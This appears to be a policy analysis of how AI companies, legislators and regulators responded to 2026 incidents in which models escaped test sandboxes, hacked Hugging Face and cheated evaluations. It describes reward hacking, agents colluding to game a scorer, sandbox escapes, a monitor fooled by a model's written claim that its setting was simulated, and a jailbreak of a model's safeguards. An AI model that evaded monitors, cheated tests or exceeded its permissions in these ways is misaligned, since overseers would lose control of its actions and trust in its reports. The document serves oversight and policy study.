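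Anthropic then tested its monitors on the records of the incidents. The new live monitor caught the behaviour reliably, as expected, since it was built after the incidents to do so. A monitor that reviews records after the event would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them. Anthropic published this failure and said it would fix the monitor, unlike the British tank enthusiasts of the 1920s and 1930s, who explained away their failed exercises.

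The false police tip dates from 18 July, before most of these measures, so it is not evidence that they failed. The model's instructions had ruled out several kinds of action on websites but had not mentioned submitting forms. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that by the time Anthropic disclosed the episode, it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The restriction makes the tests less realistic and is meant to be temporary, so it is not yet a new way of working.

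### Changes to training

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, companies train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Faults in some tasks let a model earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Anthropic thinks such tasks contribute disproportionately to later bad behaviour. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew models could cheat on, and it began attacking outside systems in simulations. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face incident, a model trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

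Anthropic has therefore continued to repair or remove faulty tasks, and it is adding more tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and that reward the model for giving up. Its researchers tested these impossible tasks on two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. The version trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

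Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out, because it suspected they made the model lazy and employees found the version without them more pleasant to use. It now says this was a mistake and that it will not make the same compromise with more powerful models.

This mostly continues Anthropic's existing work of repairing old tasks and writing new ones. The promise about compromises is a bigger change because it settles which aim takes priority when a safer model is less pleasant to use. Argyris and Schön would call that double-loop learning, provided that Anthropic keeps the promise, which will first be seriously tested when a safer version of a model looks likely to sell worse.

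Anthropic had begun repairing its training tasks months before the incidents, so it had a reason to favour a diagnosis that called for more of that work. Its experiments are good evidence that cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour, but they don't prove that such cheating caused the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic says it found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Newer models seem better. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, two of them took a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real system.

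OpenAI's plan for training is similar. It is expanding its use of graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also writing exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other models and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. It says these changes accelerate existing work.

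Doctrinal reform also requires rewarding people for working in the new way. In Rosen's theory, a new method takes hold when specialising in it becomes a good career. The published plans cover tools, rules and temporary staff transfers, but don't mention pay or promotion. Any of the new rules may therefore matter less than whether the engineers who moved to safety work advance as fast as those who stayed on model training.

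### Outside investigators

OpenAI allowed three outsiders to study its models' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the three published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

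*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the three, summarises the main findings. About 1,200 *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, had cooperated in a way that OpenAI had not approved. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Stronger isolation makes escape harder but does not reduce a model's readiness to cheat. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's new graders at least address the cheating.

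OpenAI set limits on the review. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, which the company had defined as the period of the incident, although the first warning signs had appeared in May. OpenAI could also remove material from the text. According to the copy in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they disclosed.

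Anthropic gave METR broader terms. Their agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Before the review started, Anthropic was collecting records for METR when it found a batch that its first search had missed, which included the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

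The companies made a real change by inviting outsiders to investigate their failures, and they gave up some control over the account of what happened. But they chose the investigators, agreed the terms and could decline next time, whereas US federal investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine an accident.

METR has counted 44 cases in which the big developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposes that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models involved and their training data. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more varied accidents went on to have fewer, so a shared record of incidents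 could teach AI companies more than each would learn from its own cases.

### Slowing down

In August both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of it had resumed by the end of the month. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

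The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for OpenAI's pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written safety policy. The framework already committed OpenAI to pausing at that point. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI therefore paused partly because of an existing rule, and it is encouraging that the company followed the rule when doing so was expensive.

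OpenAI has also begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could become a doctrinal reform, depending on what the new version contains.

The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting its new security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections against misuse (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

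Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI research when necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

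In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the stage in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment. Amodei said that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He probably still had the summer's incidents in mind, since his September essay had linked to Anthropic's account of its incidents when it mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

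Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

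Both descriptions can be right, because a six-week delay may take away a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also doesn't cover how much safer the model will be after six more weeks of security and alignment work, which was the stated aim. But Amodei argued in his September essay for slowing capabilities in general, and the delay achieves very little by that standard.

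Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The forecasters thought this more useful than the pretraining delay. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to the rule, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated a delay of 37 days to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They point out that researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two.

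### Which changes pass the tests?

The oldest measures are less than five months old, so none can pass the test of lasting yet. The table shows how they do on the other two tests.

| Measure | Does it address a diagnosed cause? | What the company gives up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation (both) | Yes: isolation failed | Engineering time | More of the same |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run (both) | Yes: nobody was watching the evaluations closely | Computing power | Change in how the work is done |
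| Pause unless staff can show an alarm is false (OpenAI) | Yes: staff underrated early signs | Uninterrupted experiments | Change in how the work is done |
| Practices for outside testers (Anthropic) | Yes: a misunderstanding with a partner | Little | Change in how the work is done |
| No live internet in internal evaluations (Anthropic) | Partly | Realistic tests | Temporary restriction |
| Rewarding models for stopping (both) | Yes, though the root cause is uncertain | Perhaps some ease of use | More of the same, unless Anthropic keeps its promise on compromises |
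| Outside investigations (both) | They help to find the cause | Some control over the story | Change, but voluntary |
| August training pauses (both) | Partly | Several weeks | Temporary; for OpenAI, partly an existing rule |
| Pretraining delay (Anthropic) | No incident prompted it | At least six weeks | Temporary |
| 14-day wait before research use (Anthropic) | No incident prompted it | Some research speed | Change in how the work is done, as an experiment |

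The companies changed more of their working methods than most armies in Accorsi's data, which usually kept their doctrine. But the comparison makes the companies look better than they should, since a rule about alarms is a much smaller change than a new way of fighting. Neither company changed its basic approach of training a more powerful model, testing it with the safeguards off and adding protections before release. OpenAI came closest when it put its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. This made further training depend on how the models behaved, but the hold lasted only weeks.

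### What organisations usually do after an AI incident

In the 2026 cases, the companies published an unusual amount about their internal work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering responses to 9,705 entries in three public collections of AI incidents. Most are ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy or a lawyer's brief that cited court cases that did not exist. The researchers used one news article for each entry and had a language model extract every reported response. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries, about 71 per cent, and the researchers could classify all but a handful of these.

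They began with an existing list of 23 kinds of control that organisations can plan in advance, from board oversight to security testing. Many real responses did not fit, so they added nine more:

- investigating the particular incident, and training or supporting the people affected;
- restricting a system's features, or where people may use it;
- action by courts and police, and action by regulators;
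- compensation and other payments, and limits on sales;
- denial, in which the responsible organisation publicly rejects blame or refuses to act.

These additions made up 37 per cent of the responses in two collections and 42 per cent in the third. About four in five classified entries included at least one of them. So planning lists leave out much of what follows a failure, partly because outsiders such as judges and regulators do a lot of it.

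Denial was rare, making up 288 of about 24,000 classified responses, or just over 1 per cent. The researchers classed only explicit refusals and reported avoidance as denial, so an organisation that quietly did nothing would usually not be counted. The model found no response in 29 per cent of entries, but some of those articles were unreadable or did not describe a real AI incident.

The figures have other weaknesses. Some incidents appear in more than one collection, and the researchers did not check whether organisations did what they announced. To check the language model's work, they had a second model compare 375 extracted responses with the original articles, and it rated 87 per cent of them faithful. Most of the errors left out a qualification such as "the company said".

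The choice of article matters more, because the researchers used the first one linked to each incident, which will often predate any slow change inside the organisation. A lawsuit or a withdrawn feature makes the news at once, but few reporters hear when engineers rewrite a training task or a rule about alarms. The study therefore probably misses many of the responses that come closest to doctrinal reform.

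## What do governments do after a disaster, and what have they done about AI?

The changes that AI companies made after the incidents of 2026 bind only those companies, while a government can bind the whole industry. But politicians who have to act quickly tend to use whatever proposal is ready, which may have been written for a different problem.

### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon spent four years in the late 1970s interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he used the interviews to explain why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. Officials start to treat a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a shocking statistic. Specialists develop proposals and argue about them among themselves. Elections, public opinion and lobbying change what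 politicians are willing to support. These processes mostly run separately, but occasionally they line up and open a *policy window*, a short period when laws can pass that could not pass before.

In Kingdon's account, the proposal often exists before the problem that gets it passed. People who have spent years on an idea watch for an event they can attach it to, much as American officers used foreign wars to support plans they already had. Policy windows also close quickly, because the public loses interest or politicians feel they have dealt with the matter.

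The theory is easier to apply after a law has passed or failed than before. If the law passed, a historian can usually find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and if it failed, the historian can conclude that one of them was missing.

An opportunity for new policy can arise without a disaster. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, gives the example of ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made AI seem urgent to politicians. The European Union amended its draft AI Act, and several countries set up institutes to test AI systems. But an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration.

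### Which disasters lead to laws

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, Congress discussed how to reduce the damage next time, because seismologists and engineers had organised themselves and came to hearings with proposals. No comparable group had formed around hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

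In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been trying to pass an oil spill law for more than a decade, but had stalled largely over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The following year it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their own laws. The act also matched the causes of the accident fairly well. Investigators had blamed, among other things, a tired crew and a captain impaired by alcohol, and the act limited tanker crews' working hours and tightened checks on drinking.

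According to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), attention to a disaster is more likely to lead to policy when the event gets heavy news coverage, it matters to much of the public, and groups already campaigning on the issue have ideas that officials can use. He also found that one disaster can undo the lessons of another. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government reorganised itself around terrorism, which he thinks hurt its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In a later article, he argued that many official "lessons learned" reports come out too soon for anyone to have learned anything, and mainly show that some action was taken.

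His cases are American, and bills are unusually easy to block in Congress. A country where the cabinet controls parliament may need less preparation to pass a law, but that control also makes it easier to pass a bad one.

### Thalidomide and Flight 800

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it because she thought the evidence of its safety was weak. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly over its prices. His drug bill was already in trouble when a Senate committee weakened it in June 1962. The Washington Post published Kelsey's story on 15 July, and in October President John F. Kennedy signed a drug law.

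The law's best-known rule, that companies must prove a drug works, came from Kefauver's bill and had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing law had kept it off the American market. The American victims were harmed during what the manufacturer called testing, when it gave the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on their patients. The disaster prompted Congress to address this cause by tightening the rules for testing drugs on people. Kefauver's stalled bill gave Congress something to pass, but his original proposals, on prices, did not become law.

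On 17 July 1996 a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many officials suspected a bomb, and within three months Congress had passed new aviation security measures and funded machines to detect explosives. It took investigators until 2000 to conclude that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The security measures had some value, since terrorists had blown up airliners before, but they did nothing about fuel tanks. The regulator did not require airlines to make the vapour less flammable until 2008.

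### The contest over blame

Politicians may know the cause of a disaster and still have reasons to pass measures that do not address it. The Dutch political scientists Arjen Boin and Paul 't Hart argued in 2003 that leaders have two conflicting jobs after a crisis. They need to calm the public by showing that the institutions in charge can cope, but they also need to persuade people that those institutions failed before they can reform them.

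In a 2009 article, Boin, 't Hart and Allan McConnell compared 15 crises and described the aftermath as a contest between accounts. People in office and their critics argue about how serious the event was, whose fault it was and whether policy should change. The result depends partly on factors unrelated to the cause. For example, a long-serving leader finds it harder to blame predecessors, and an inquiry run by experts tends to be less critical of the government than one run by politicians.

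### Warning shots and treaties

An AI system can cause harm far from the country that regulates it, so some researchers hope that a warning shot would lead to international agreements. The Option Space compared several earlier shocks and concluded that agreements are more likely when a trusted international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align and somebody has a solution ready.

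The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 met these conditions. Radioactive fallout spread across Europe, and Swedish nuclear workers detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both Cold War blocs belonged, drafted two conventions, which countries adopted within five months. One requires early warning of an accident, and the other covers help for the affected country. These addressed the Soviet Union's silence, but not the reactor design and working practices that caused the explosion. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994.

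The newsletter's second example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The newsletter credits the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and solutions that already existed, including substitutes made by the chemical company DuPont. But the United States had banned the chemicals in most spray cans in 1978, and countries had signed a framework treaty two months before scientists published the discovery. The ozone hole sped up negotiations that had already begun. Industry's support was also incomplete when governments signed the protocol, as DuPont did not promise to stop making the chemicals until 1988.

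Other shocks led to less. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 brought calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan got the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international plan. However, the conventions on early warning and assistance already existed. After COVID-19, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join.

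The response to a small accident can still shape the response to a larger one. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty, but the inspection institute that American nuclear companies set up after it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

The newsletter uses a few selected, well-known cases and describes its conclusions as a rough map. It predicted that investigators would struggle to trace an AI incident to its source. But when Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it, tracing the source took only five days because OpenAI came forward.

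### Two bills that were ready in July

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two AI bills. Both look like the ready-made proposals Kingdon describes.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, quotes Lieu calling it "urgent, common sense legislation" for a model that had gone rogue. But the posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that this was before Hugging Face had told the public about the breach. By coincidence, that was also the day Hugging Face shut the models out.

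The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department decided that one had occurred, it could order the company to act, including by shutting the system down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company up to 20 million dollars a day.

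It is unclear whether any of this would have applied to the July break-in. A "covered incident" must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (*red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), and OpenAI's models were taking a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new powers. A company is also covered only if it sells access to a system and earned at least 500 million dollars from it the year before, and one of the models in the break-in was unreleased.

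A lawyer could argue the other side, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could rely on that phrase instead. The bill would let the department adjust by rule which companies and systems the act covers, but not what counts as an incident.

Some exemption for testing makes sense, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report it every time they succeeded would soon stop looking. Exempting only events that stay inside the test system would have protected testers and still required the July incident to be reported.

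A kill switch also addresses an inability to stop a model, which the July investigations did not find. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation after the security alert in June but chose not to. A government order might overrule such a decision, but only if the government knew about it in time. The bill allows 15 days for a report, and the models were inside Hugging Face for about two days.

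The government had already shown in June that it could take a model offline under existing law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors also cited this episode. A purpose-built power would be more precise than export law and give companies a right of appeal, which is a better argument for the bill than the break-in.

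In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it with a better chance of passing, because he will then join the leadership of a new Democratic majority in the House.

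Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. They took it from a broader AI bill they had published in draft in June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an independent auditor every year to check that they had. Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses as independent of the industry would also assess the biggest developers.

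This bill comes closer to addressing the July incidents. The plans would have to cover how a company decides whether to use a model internally before selling it. The list of "critical safety incidents" includes any loss of control of a model, with no general exemption for tests, but the bill does not define loss of control.

The FRONTIER Act faces the same dispute that held up the oil spill law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject federal rules that stop states from going further. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but no new text had appeared by the end of the month.

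Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety campaigners thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was imprecise and promised to rewrite. Companies' drafts can be useful because companies often know most about how their own tests fail, but this one would have set the rules for the company that wrote it. The court requirement would also make it hard to act on a warning as early as June's.

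### A pledge, a probe and a task force

President Donald Trump's administration preferred voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or founders of leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The signatories acknowledged that Congress might later make these steps law, and Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court (Hürriyet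 Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*).

In Accorsi's data, whichever side the public blamed after a war tended to lose control of the reforms. After the AI incidents, the companies whose models had broken into other people's systems kept control of the reforms. One reason may be that Trump and the companies shared an interest in a reassuring account. At the signing, Trump praised the executives for the economic growth that AI would bring. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

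The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, took a harder line a day later. It announced an investigation of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the first major regulatory action in the United States since the incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in mid-October that the FTC had already started work in the summer and that both companies had received subpoenas. Each subpoena was 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported on 26 October that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

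The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. That power is a poor fit for a break-in whose victim was another company, and the agency has no rule on how to isolate a test system. But it has used the same power for years against companies that protected customers' data badly, and those cases often end in settlements that require a security programme and regular outside assessments for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI company would be narrower than a law, but it would probably last much longer than most measures AI companies adopt on their own.

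The investigation may also discourage disclosure. The FTC began with the two companies that had published the most about their failures, although it said others would follow. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was also looking at METR, one of the outside investigators. If companies are subpoenaed only when they disclose failures, the next one with embarrassing test records has a reason to say less.

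On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Three weeks earlier, he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By early November he had told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, Congress recognises a problem and has several proposals, but the president's position makes strict legislation hard to pass.

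### Did anyone have to report the incidents?

Some reporting laws already existed when the models broke out, but their authors had been thinking of much larger disasters.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophe also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of both thresholds. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke deception. The July test was designed to measure hacking, so that clause might apply, but only if the deception materially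 increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act copies much of this list but drops the requirement that somebody die or get hurt, so its definition would probably have covered the July break-in.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days. The act does not apply to testing a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exempts its unreleased model, but it could hardly argue the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same break-in.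 Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, so it now has the means to settle whether the exemption applies.

New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for a report, but it takes effect in January 2027.

### Do the responses fit the causes?

In their investigations, the companies blamed weak isolation of test systems, poor monitoring, staff who played down early warnings, and training that had rewarded models for cheating. The table compares the official responses with these causes.

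| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Which diagnosed cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | None directly, and it exempts structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; Trahan has proposed changes | Weak oversight of models in internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress in October; company promised to reword part | Weak oversight, with looser rules for evaluators |
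| White House agreement | Signed; voluntary | Monitoring and ignored warnings, if auditors look at tests |
| FTC investigation | Demanding documents and testimony | Perhaps all of them, if it leads to a settlement |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None directly; probably did not require a report in July |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August | Arguably required a report, which helps others learn |
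| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Too late for these incidents |

Independent audits are the most promising idea, and both the White House agreement and the FRONTIER Act include them. An auditor who asked to see Anthropic's test environments might have noticed the open internet connection. But audits under the bill check whether a company follows its own plan for catastrophic risks, so a company can pass even if its plan leaves out a real danger. Anthropic had overlooked its outside evaluations because they seemed low-risk, and a plan could omit them for the same reason.

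No official response deals with how companies train models. Regulating training would be difficult, because inspectors would need to understand the training tasks, and the researchers themselves are unsure how much such tasks contributed. Governments still have reason to try, because the problem goes beyond the two companies. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14 per cent. Attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common methods.

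## How would AI companies and regulators react to a more serious incident?

Nobody died when AI models broke out of their tests in 2026, so the responses to those incidents may not show how companies and regulators would react to a disaster. Some people expect a disaster to lead to regulation where argument has not. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell, a computer scientist, said the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to act. Others think people would misread a disaster or use it to justify plans they already had.

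### The case that a disaster would bring action

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online essay, makes the optimistic case. No deaths have been conclusively linked to Three Mile Island, yet the essay argues that the accident led to regulation so heavy that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. COVID-19 killed millions but led to much less change. The essay attributes the difference to blame, since people can blame a reactor's owner but tend to see a virus as a natural event. An AI disaster would also have someone to blame, probably a large technology company that many politicians already dislike.

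This argument works only if the public sees that AI caused the harm and public anger leads to limits on research. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. American electricity companies had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand slowed, and a large movement was already campaigning against nuclear power. Commenters on the essay pointed out that a country can make its own reactors safe whatever its neighbours do, whereas AI research can move abroad. One imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI and others blaming hackers or thieves. In this scenario, the public has lost interest by the time the evidence points to the AI.

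### The case that people would misread it

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks serious incidents normally cause confusion. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), she imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut and another a bad software update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on a different one. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next, so campaigners have to persuade people beforehand.

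The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in counts partly against Elmore's view. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes two letters that OpenAI received on 3 August. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. The officials complained about weak controls, a problem anybody can understand without a theory of AI risk. Elmore could reply that they learned only the lesson they were ready for, that one company had been careless.

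Officials had paid far less attention to earlier incidents, some of which did more harm. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test system and posted on public websites. The essay suggests that the July incidents got attention partly because the companies themselves called them important. If so, companies have a lot of influence over which incidents are treated as warnings.

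### The case that it would teach the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, make a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent system would not launch a clumsy attack that people could survive and study. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a weaker AI, and the remedies it prompted would be designed for weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

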